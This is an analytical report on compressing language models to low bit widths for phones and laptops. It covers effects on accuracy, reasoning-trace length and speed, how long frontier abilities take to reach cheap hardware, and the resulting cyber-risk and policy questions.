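The approach that takes the least compute is to round a model's parameters after training. The simplest methods round each parameter separately. Better ones, such as GPTQ, run a small sample of text through the model and adjust the parameters not yet rounded to offset the errors from those already rounded. This keeps each layer's output on that sample nearly the same as before, but it doesn't measure the effect on a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens.

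A developer can instead train the model with the rounding in place. The model makes predictions with rounded parameters, while the training program adjusts a more precise copy of them to reduce errors. A tiny change to a parameter usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the program calculates each adjustment as if there were no rounding. Over many steps, the parameters can settle on rounded values that work well together.

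Rounding a model's weights during training takes much more memory than rounding them afterward. *Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a model of 3.8 billion parameters, rounding to 2 bits afterward takes about 1 GB, while full training with rounding takes 54 GB. The training program has to hold the original model, the new one and several extra numbers for every parameter.

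### Bonsai 27B

In July 2026 PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, released two compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* calls it the first model of its class to run on a phone. The ternary version has three levels and is meant for laptops. The 1-bit version has two levels and, at 3.9 GB, fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML tested both on 15 benchmarks with reasoning turned on:

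| Category | Original | Ternary | 1-bit | Points lost at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

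Scores fall a little in mathematics and a lot in tool use and instruction following. PrismML describes mathematics and coding as "nearly untouched", but the original model gets almost everything right on the mathematics tests, so even a large proportional increase in mistakes lowers the score only slightly. At 1 bit, the share of wrong answers rises from 4.7% to 8.3% in mathematics and from 20% to 34% in tool use, an increase of about 70 to 80% in both cases. On the 2026 AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, even the ternary version missed 12.5% of the problems, compared with 6.7% for the original.

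The fall in tool use matters most for PrismML's own case for the model. The company argues that local models suit agents because an agent may call a model hundreds of times in one job, and each extra call on the user's own device is free. It also says on its technical page that long coding jobs are not yet a strong point of the ternary version.

Still, these are good scores for the size. The ordinary 2.8-bit version takes up 9.4 GB but averaged only 72.7 in PrismML's tests, below the 3.9 GB Bonsai. The 2.8-bit version scored 88.9 on a broad knowledge test but only 57.5 on the 2026 AIME, so a quick test can miss the damage from compression. The ordinary 5.2-bit version lost almost nothing, averaging 85.0.

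All of these figures come from the company, and there is little outside evidence. Discussion titles on PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf* page from the days after the release include praise for the 1-bit version and a complaint about severe degradation in Russian. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* cites a CNBC report that Apple and other companies are testing the models for speed, power use and performance, but gives no results.

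#### Speed and battery use on the phone

A 12 GB iPhone lets a single app use only about 6 GB, so the 7.2 GB ternary version doesn't fit. The 1-bit version does, and it leaves room for a long trace because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a KV cache that grows with the text. At 4 bits per number, a trace of 32,000 tokens needs roughly 0.5 GB. If the 1-bit version also needs the 1.3 GB of working memory that PrismML reports for the ternary version, the total, including the weights, is about 5.7 GB.

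The Decoder, citing PrismML's white paper, reports that the 1-bit version generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and 672 tokens per 1% of battery. At these rates, a direct answer of 300 tokens would take 27 seconds, while a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would take 15 minutes and use 15% of the battery. The chip began to slow slightly after just over five minutes, by which point the model would have generated about 3,300 tokens.

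Laptops are much faster. PrismML measured 26 tokens per second for the ternary version on a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip and up to 87 for the 1-bit version on the more expensive M5 Max. At those speeds, 10,000 tokens take about six and a half minutes on the M5 Pro and two minutes on the M5 Max.

These estimates assume that a compressed model needs no more tokens than the original. Neither PrismML's announcement nor its technical page gives the lengths of reasoning traces, and other research suggests that the assumption is often wrong.

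### Trace length at 4 and 3 bits

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured the effect on three open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus with 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. They compressed each model's weights to 4 bits and to 3 bits after training, in groups of 128 parameters. They compared simple rounding with GPTQ and three other methods designed to limit the damage from compression (AWQ, HQQ and ParoQuant).

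The models then answered questions from six reasoning tests in mathematics, science, coding and general problem-solving. Lian and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely next token, which removes the randomness that normally makes traces vary. The table shows the results for the two Qwen models. Accuracy is the average across the six tests, and growth is the average increase in trace length over the 16-bit original.

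| Method | Bits | 4B accuracy | 4B trace growth | 30B accuracy | 30B trace growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| Simple rounding | 4 | 61.2% | 43% | 75.6% | 43% |
| GPTQ | 4 | 71.6% | 12% | 74.6% | 4% |
| AWQ | 4 | 73.2% | 8% | 74.1% | 14% |
| HQQ | 4 | 70.7% | 6% | 77.3% | 4% |
| ParoQuant | 4 | 72.8% | 5% | not reported | not reported |
| GPTQ | 3 | 67.1% | 49% | 74.7% | 19% |
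| AWQ | 3 | 45.7% | 276% | 68.4% | 33% |
| HQQ | 3 | 55.4% | 292% | 64.4% | 60% |
| ParoQuant | 3 | 66.4% | 25% | not reported | not reported |

At 4 bits, the better methods preserved accuracy and lengthened traces by 4 to 14%. At 3 bits, the traces grew much more, even in one case where accuracy held up. With GPTQ, the 30B model was as accurate as the original, but its traces were 19% longer, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the extra computation.

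The researchers used 30 questions from the AIME and 100 from each of the other tests, so small differences in accuracy mean little, and the compressed versions that beat the original probably did so by chance. The largest increases in trace length also depend heavily on one test. With 3-bit AWQ, the 4B model's traces grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600 on short Python tasks, but by 45% on the AIME. The Phi results are harder to use because a formatting mismatch gave the model a score of zero on one coding test, and because the researchers report trace lengths only for the Qwen models.

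The extra text was often repetitive. On the Python tasks, the 3-bit GPTQ versions wrote more steps, and more of those steps nearly duplicated another one. For the 30B model, traces grew more on questions the original had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong, so the growth doesn't come mainly from problems that were already too hard for the original.

Lian and colleagues also tested models compressed with GPTQ on tool use over several turns. At 4 bits, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 50.9%, and it wrote 13% more reasoning. At 3 bits, its accuracy fell to 31.4%. The 30B model's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.3% at 3 bits, and it wrote 24% more reasoning. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the extra reasoning came from longer passages between calls. The same 3-bit 30B model had lost almost no accuracy in mathematics and coding, which fits PrismML's finding that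 compression harms tool use more.

### When compression saves time

The time to write an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. Compression therefore saves time only if:

speedup per token > new trace length ÷ old trace length

Lian and colleagues report a case in which compressing a model's weights did not save time. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to answer a set of general reasoning questions at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. If both measurements are right, the 4-bit model must have written about 1.23 to 1.43 times as many tokens, because it ran at that higher speed for 1.02 times as long (292 ÷ 285).

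The researchers don't name the compression method they timed, but GPTQ fits their timings. GPTQ lengthened traces on those questions by 27.8%, so it had to generate each token more than 1.278 times as fast to save any time. With a 1.2-fold speedup the run would have taken 303 seconds, and with a 1.4-fold speedup it would have taken 260. AWQ lengthened the same traces by only 7%, so it would have saved time at any speedup between 1.2 and 1.4.

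The example comes from an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip on which compression speeds up a small model fairly little. Small hardware usually gains more because memory bandwidth limits it more. On the Jetson board that Kubwimana and Huang tested, an 8-billion-parameter model generated text about 2.6 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. If its traces grew by 12%, it would still finish about 2.3 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 1.12). At 4 bits, longer traces reduce the benefit on a laptop or an embedded board but are unlikely to cancel it.

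At 2 bits, longer reasoning can do much more than cancel the speed gained from compression. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The 2-bit versions generated tokens 1.62 and 3.04 times as fast as the originals, respectively. On easy tests where the 2-bit 32B model stayed accurate, it finished about 2.6 times as fast as the original. But in eight combinations of model and test where the reasoning traces became unstable, their average length rose 6.8-fold, from 1,792 tokens to 12,222. The 2-bit models took more than four times as long as the originals overall.

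A low limit on answer length can hide the longer reasoning that compression can cause. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the program cuts off runaway traces early, so compression appears to save more time than it would in normal use. Alimaskina and colleagues therefore used a limit of 32,000 tokens for their main tests.

Longer traces also cause queues in a data centre. Lian and colleagues ran the 30B model on an H100 with 64 requests at once and found that when traces grew by 10%, the 90th-percentile wait rose by a third, from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds. Someone running a model on their own laptop has no queue, so their wait grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace.

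### Loops and abandoned answers

Alimaskina and colleagues describe two ways compressed models go wrong. In some traces, the model repeats itself without reaching an answer. In others, it writes an answer but keeps checking and restating it until it hits the token limit.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studied the abandoned answers more closely in four of DeepSeek's distilled students and QwQ-32B. In the most extreme case, compressing the 1.5-billion-parameter student to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average trace from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

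The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The 16-bit model made 72 errors on 500 problems. In 19 of those errors, the right answer appeared in the trace but the model didn't give it as its final answer. The 3-bit model made 265 errors, and about half of them (139) were of this kind.

To find out why, Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions the same text and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next token. These differed most where the original gave no single token a high probability. The probabilities of "wait", "but" and "alternatively" were among those that changed most, while those of mathematical symbols hardly changed. Rounding errors are too small to matter when one token has a probability of 95%. But if "so" has 42% and "wait" has 40%, a small error can make "wait" more likely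 than "so", and generating "wait" starts another round of checking.

This explanation is well supported. Making 50 such words less likely shortened the traces, and making them more likely lengthened the traces by up to 445%. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. But Lotfi and colleagues present it as explaining one kind of failure, and it doesn't account for the arithmetic and planning mistakes that compression also causes.

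### Why small models suffer more

The same study shows how the damage varies with the model. These are averages over five tests with 3-bit AWQ:

| Model | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Tokens, 16 bits | Tokens, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 48.5% | 29.0% | 11,200 | 28,000 |
| Qwen 7B student | 63.5% | 57.3% | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Llama 8B student | 61.3% | 46.8% | 9,600 | 10,100 |
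| Qwen 14B student | 70.7% | 66.7% | 8,500 | 9,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 72.9% | 9,900 | 10,500 |

The smallest model lost the most accuracy, and its traces grew by 150%. Alimaskina and colleagues found a similar gap at 2 bits, where the score on MATH-500 fell from 93% to 65% for the 32B model and from 92% to 17% for the 8B model. Small models probably lose more because they are more often unsure of the next token, so rounding errors have more chances to change the trace. They also have fewer spare parameters to absorb the errors. None of these studies tests either explanation directly. Size also isn't the only factor, since the Llama student lost more than twice as much accuracy as a Qwen student of nearly the same size, with little growth in its traces.

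Extreme compression does the most damage to small models, where it is least necessary. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up only 0.75 GB at 4 bits per weight, so going down to 3 bits saves less than 0.2 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model can't fit on a phone without extreme compression, but its larger capacity also makes the compression less damaging.

A fair comparison for a phone is therefore between a large model at very few bits and a smaller one at 4 bits that takes up the same memory. Bonsai's 3.9 GB is about the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The 1-bit version averages 91.7 on four mathematics tests, two of them AIME exams, so even with 100% on the other two it must average at least 83% on the AIME exams. Bondarenko and colleagues' retrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% on the 2025 AIME before compression. This suggests that the larger model is better at mathematics,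 though it also started from a newer and stronger original. A test that compared models from the same generation and also measured trace lengths and tool use would be more informative.

### How far retraining repairs the damage

Retraining helps a great deal but doesn't restore the original model. Lian and colleagues tried DiscQuant, which chooses how to round the parameters by training the whole model on the task. At 3 bits, their 4B model reached 68% accuracy with an average of 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens for the original. GPTQ gave 65% and 12,000 tokens when they calibrated it on mathematical reasoning traces, but only 28% and 30,000 tokens when they used Wikipedia text. Choosing better calibration text takes almost no extra compute and made a larger difference than the retraining.

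At 2 bits, the way the device stores the parameters matters more. Sukthanker and colleagues found that models compressed by rounding each parameter separately after training scored about 29% on a set of question-answering tests, no better than chance, and zero on mathematics word problems and coding. Models compressed with codebooks, which round several parameters together, did better. In one version, the codebook holds 65,536 patterns of eight numbers, and the device stores which pattern is closest to each group of eight parameters. This takes 16 bits per group, or 2 bits per parameter, but the patterns can match combinations that are common in the model.

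Compressing Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with a codebook lowered its question-answering score from 71 to 63. Its average on mathematics word problems and coding fell from 73 to 37, even with the best choice of sample text. Sukthanker and colleagues then retrained only the codebook, with the original model as teacher, which raised that average to about 50, still well below its original level. In a related run, this retraining took roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of the computing needed to train DeepSeek's smallest student.

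Their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B were better on the same tests, where the best 2-bit version matched the original. On harder problems from MATH-500, though, a 2-bit version scored 40.5%, compared with 72.1% for the original, and often got stuck in loops. Penalizing tokens that had already appeared raised its score to 63.4% and the original's to 77.1%, leaving a gap of about 14 points.

Such controls suit small devices because they need no extra memory. The word penalty used by Lotfi and colleagues raised the average accuracy of the 3-bit 1.5B student from 29.0% to 35.2% and shortened its traces by about a quarter. However, the original model still scored 48.5% with far fewer tokens.

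Alimaskina and colleagues got much larger gains by detecting loops. If the same run of 20 tokens appears four times within the last 1,024, their program returns any answer the model has already written. If the model hasn't written one, the program starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised the 8B model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. But the 16-bit version takes up about 16 GB, so a phone that needs the 2-bit model can't hold both. The method makes more sense on a laptop with enough memory or when the device can send hard problems to a data centre.

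Compression reliably achieves only one of the three senses in which a model can "run" on a device, which is fitting in memory. A buyer can reasonably expect usable speed at 4 bits with a good method, but below that it depends on the model, the method and the task. To judge speed, the buyer needs to know the trace length as well as the tokens per second. Compression alone can't make a local model as capable as frontier models, since it is meant to preserve an existing model's ability. The 1-bit Bonsai shows that much of that ability can fit on a phone, but a long trace takes 15 minutes, which is too slow for most phone uses.

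## How long frontier ability takes to reach cheap hardware

The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a benchmark score and a model on a given class of hardware matching it. The frontier keeps moving, so small models match the scores of older frontier models. The lag matters to the argument from efficiency because it indicates how soon an ability that only a few companies have today could run on machines that millions of people own.

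### Lag in months and gap in ability

The simplest way to calculate the lag is model by model:

lag = release date of the small model − date a frontier model first reached the same score

The gap in ability is a different measurement. It is the best frontier score on a given day minus the best score of a small model on the same day. If the frontier improves at a steady rate, the two are linked:

gap ≈ lag × the frontier's rate of progress

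Reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a six-month lag behind the frontier means a gap of about 7 points. Models without reasoning gain 6 points a year, and at that rate the same lag would mean a gap of 3 points. When progress speeds up, the gap can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same or shrinks.

In one extreme case, scores on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If scores rose steadily, that lag equaled a gap of about 36 percentage points.

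The same thing happens on broader tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the lag formula to open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a lag of 3.4 months. But the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

### A single gaming card in 2025

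In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on one top gaming card, then the RTX 5090, lag behind the frontier. It first calculated that the card could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter plus some overhead, a model that size takes 21.6 GB. The KV cache for 8,000 tokens adds about 7 GB and the supporting software about 2 GB, so the total nearly fills the card's 32 GB.

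They then fitted one straight line to the best scores of frontier models over time and another to the best scores of models within the size limit. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months:

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional questions | 7.3 months |
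| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by users who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

A model can nearly match the frontier score from a few months earlier and still be far behind the current one. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below o1's score from seven months earlier. By then, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%.

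Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure fits this warning, because tuning a model to win many users' votes is harder than tuning it to a fixed set of questions. It isn't proof, since users may also prefer large models for their wider knowledge. Measured by the same votes, small models were improving faster than the frontier, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

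The memory calculation may also overestimate how large a reasoning model can fit. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which would raise the KV cache to about 16 GB. That would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs with smaller caches, such as Bonsai 27B, reduce the problem.

Epoch AI also gave the card's price as under $2,500, less than half of what it cost by late 2026.

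### Laptop-size models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* reports a score of 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for an Alibaba model released in February 2026. The model would fit on a 32 GB laptop at 4 bits per weight. The frontier passed 144 in March 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the lag was about 11 months. This estimate is rough, because the 90% range for the small model's score, 141 to 151, covers about nine months of frontier progress. The best score is now 173, and a small model has to gain more than a point a month to keep the gap from growing.

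The lag looks shorter on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting by April, eight months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 also has a higher setting, so the small model may not have matched the best score of August 2025.

The two models had the same total but different strengths. The Qwen model scored higher on agent tasks (55 against 46) and lower on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers (−42 against −10). It also wrote 98 million tokens to complete the index, which would take 44 days at 26 tokens per second, the speed PrismML measured for a compressed model of this size on a laptop. With reasoning turned off, the Qwen model's total fell from 42 to 37, but it wrote about a quarter as many tokens, which is probably a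 better trade-off on a laptop.

The lag seemed to shrink further over the summer. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that the August model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4 from March, so the laptop-size Qwen model was only about five months behind the frontier. It was about two months behind GLM-5.2, an open model 28 times its size.

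A few months later, the same Qwen model looked much weaker:

| Date | Index | Laptop-size model | Score | Best frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 144 | 157 |
| April 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4 | Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 57 |
| August 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 | 60 (June) |
| November 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 58 (October) |

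The model hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests in its index, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The first Inkling model scored 41 at its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), and now scores 12 on Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines* page. Part of the wider gap also comes from newer frontier models that had come out by October.

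What "matching the frontier" means still depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* lists nine tests for the new version, and five are agent tasks, such as automating office software, changing code in real projects and doing scientific work in a terminal. The small model had nearly caught up on the older and easier tests, where the best models had less room to pull ahead, but it is much further behind on work that takes many steps. To express that gap in months, Artificial Analysis would have to run older frontier models through the same nine tests.

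The range of 6 to 12 months from 2025 still seems about right for self-contained questions on a good laptop or gaming graphics card. The evidence suggests a wide gap on long agent tasks, where the lag is unknown.

### Phones

Phones are further behind, though small models for them have also improved quickly. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* (2026) lists a score of 27 on the April version of the Intelligence Index for a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That was 15 points below the 27-billion-parameter model and 30 below the frontier. But it beat Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model from ten months earlier, which had 235 billion parameters and scored 20.

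In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began testing models in the compressed form that a phone would load. Its *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) covers 41 compressed versions, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The score averages five tests, which cover tool calling, instruction following, factual recall, science and mathematics. Liquid AI, which makes several of the leading models, ran the speed tests, though Artificial Analysis checked its method.

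The two best models scored 63. One of them, Nanbeige4.2-3B, got 67% on GPQA Diamond. According to Epoch AI, o1 was the first model to pass 67%, in December 2024, so this phone model lagged the frontier by up to 20 months. The best science score of any phone model was 79%, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 18 months earlier.

The phone models did much worse on factual knowledge. None recalled more than 15% of the facts on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

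These scores allow each model up to 16,000 tokens, which few phone users would wait for. When Artificial Analysis limited every answer to what the phone could write in one minute, the ranking reversed:

| Model | Score with 16,000 tokens | Score with one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens per second on the phone, or about 850 in a minute, so it rarely finishes its reasoning in that time. The winning model is much faster because it uses only about a billion active parameters per token. How long frontier ability takes to reach a phone therefore depends heavily on how long the user is willing to wait for an answer.

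Small models still rarely finish long agent tasks. Artificial Analysis left its agent tests out of its phone set because nearly all of these models score close to zero on them.

In one comparison of small models, ability took less than eight months to move from a laptop to a phone. Google released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives it 254 on another combined scale, the Progress Index. By November, K2 Horizon 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had 263. At 4 bits, it takes up about 3.5 GB and fits on a phone. If frontier ability takes 6 to 12 months to reach a laptop, it reaches a phone within 20 months, which agrees with the science scores.

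### Open-weight models of any size

Published figures for the lag of open models are often shorter than these. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. This gives a longer lag than a comparison on release day alone, because the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out.

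The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these estimates. A model that is probably still a little behind can therefore count as caught up. When the researchers required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

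The gap in ability supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, and the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain that much at 14 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

That gap matters most on long tasks. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points behind can handle tasks only about a third as long.

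Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that secret tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often use outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and some of those companies may run the models less well than their developers do.

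None of these figures measures the lag for small hardware, because the leading open-weight models are very large. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB. That is 12 times the memory of an RTX 5090 and three times that of the best MacBook Pro, so running it at a useful speed would take at least three B200 chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, needs more than twice as much memory as GLM-5.2. The four-month lag therefore applies to people who can buy or rent several data-centre chips.

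### The lag in cyber capabilities

Cyberattacks are the best-studied dangerous use of AI, and here too the measurements cover large open-weight models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

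The lag was longer on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and because AISI can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

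Other measurements fall in or near the same range. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

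Single tests can give a very different picture. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known weaknesses but trailed both at building working attacks. Axios also reports that Chinese laboratories are training their open models specifically for such tasks.

An attacker can also make up for an older model by running it for longer. In the Lyptus study, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete doubled every 5.7 months, so open models were about one doubling behind. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, a patient attacker could more than make up for the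 lag, though a weaker model may well gain less.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Lag and gap are the visible results of two effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training. If i is the spending in dollars, then:

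performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here the function fₕ converts dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts FLOP into performance and improves as methods get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Greater efficiency makes a given ability cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers get more ability from a given budget, including those with the largest budgets (the performance effect).

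Suppose a large developer can spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run and a small one 10²⁴. With current methods, ability X takes 10²⁵ FLOP and ability Y takes 10²⁷. Then better methods make all training ten times as efficient:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Abilities before | X | neither |
| Effective compute after | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
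| Abilities after | X and Y | X |

The small developer gained X through the access effect, and the large one gained Y through the performance effect. The large developer still has 100 times as much effective compute as the small one. Someone who looked only at X would wrongly conclude that the small developer had caught up.

The example also gives a lag. If efficiency keeps rising at a steady rate and neither budget changes:

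lag in years = log(ratio of the two budgets) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If a large developer has 100 times the budget of a small one and efficiency improves tenfold each year, the small developer is two years behind. If the large developer quadruples its budget and the small one doesn't, the lag grows to 2.6 years. Pilz and colleagues consider this kind of scaling one of the main reasons leaders pull ahead.

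Real lags have been shorter than the formula suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, Moonshot should have needed just over a year to catch up with 11 times less compute. It came within 2 index points of GPT-5 in less than six months.

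One likely reason is that the simple version of the model assumes developers can use only the abilities of models they train themselves, when in practice they can also learn from published models or distill from stronger ones. Pilz and colleagues discuss this limit and note that a leading developer who publishes a model's parameters removes the cost barrier. This matters even more for small hardware, since a laptop owner doesn't pay for any training.

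#### When leaders lose their advantage

The performance effect keeps leaders ahead only while extra performance is useful. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, leaders had almost nothing to gain and everyone else could catch up. The old version of the Intelligence Index may have been approaching a similar ceiling in the summer of 2026, which would explain why the small models seemed so close. Many everyday requests may also have such a ceiling.

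Where people compete directly, however, as in stock trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the reward, so an older model loses value even though its ability hasn't changed.

Large developers may also gain more from the same improvement, because the most important methods work best at large scale. A method that gives a large developer a tenfold gain might give a small one only a fivefold gain.

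### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues use the two effects to argue for close oversight of the largest developers. Most dangerous abilities probably need high performance, so they should appear first in the models of developers with the most compute. Others then gain those abilities through the access effect. During the "critical period" in between, the leader can test the model and warn governments, and both can build defences. The leader can also use its better models for defence, for example to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models find them.

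The argument doesn't require the leader to stay ahead for ever, which makes it more robust than a claim that small developers can't catch up. But it does depend on the leader noticing the danger. Measured lags run from one public release to another, so the time available is:

time to prepare = lag + time the leader holds the model before release − time it takes to notice the ability

Withholding a model or releasing it in stages delays the spread of its abilities to cheap hardware. Axios reports that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October, Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may discover some dangerous abilities only after a model is widely available.

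There are also exceptions to the claim that large developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues note that similar specialised tools could play a part in developing biological weapons. Spending heavily on general-purpose models does not give a developer advance warning of such tools.

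#### Whether the lag is long enough

After 4 to 7 months, which AISI calls a short window, people outside the leading companies can run models with comparable cyber abilities on data-centre chips, without the developer's monitoring and with safeguards they can remove. Similar abilities take longer to reach laptops, where no hosting company could notice the misuse either. Nobody has measured the lag to laptops for cyberattacks, but the weak scores of small models on long tasks suggest it is longer than the 6 to 12 months for exam questions.

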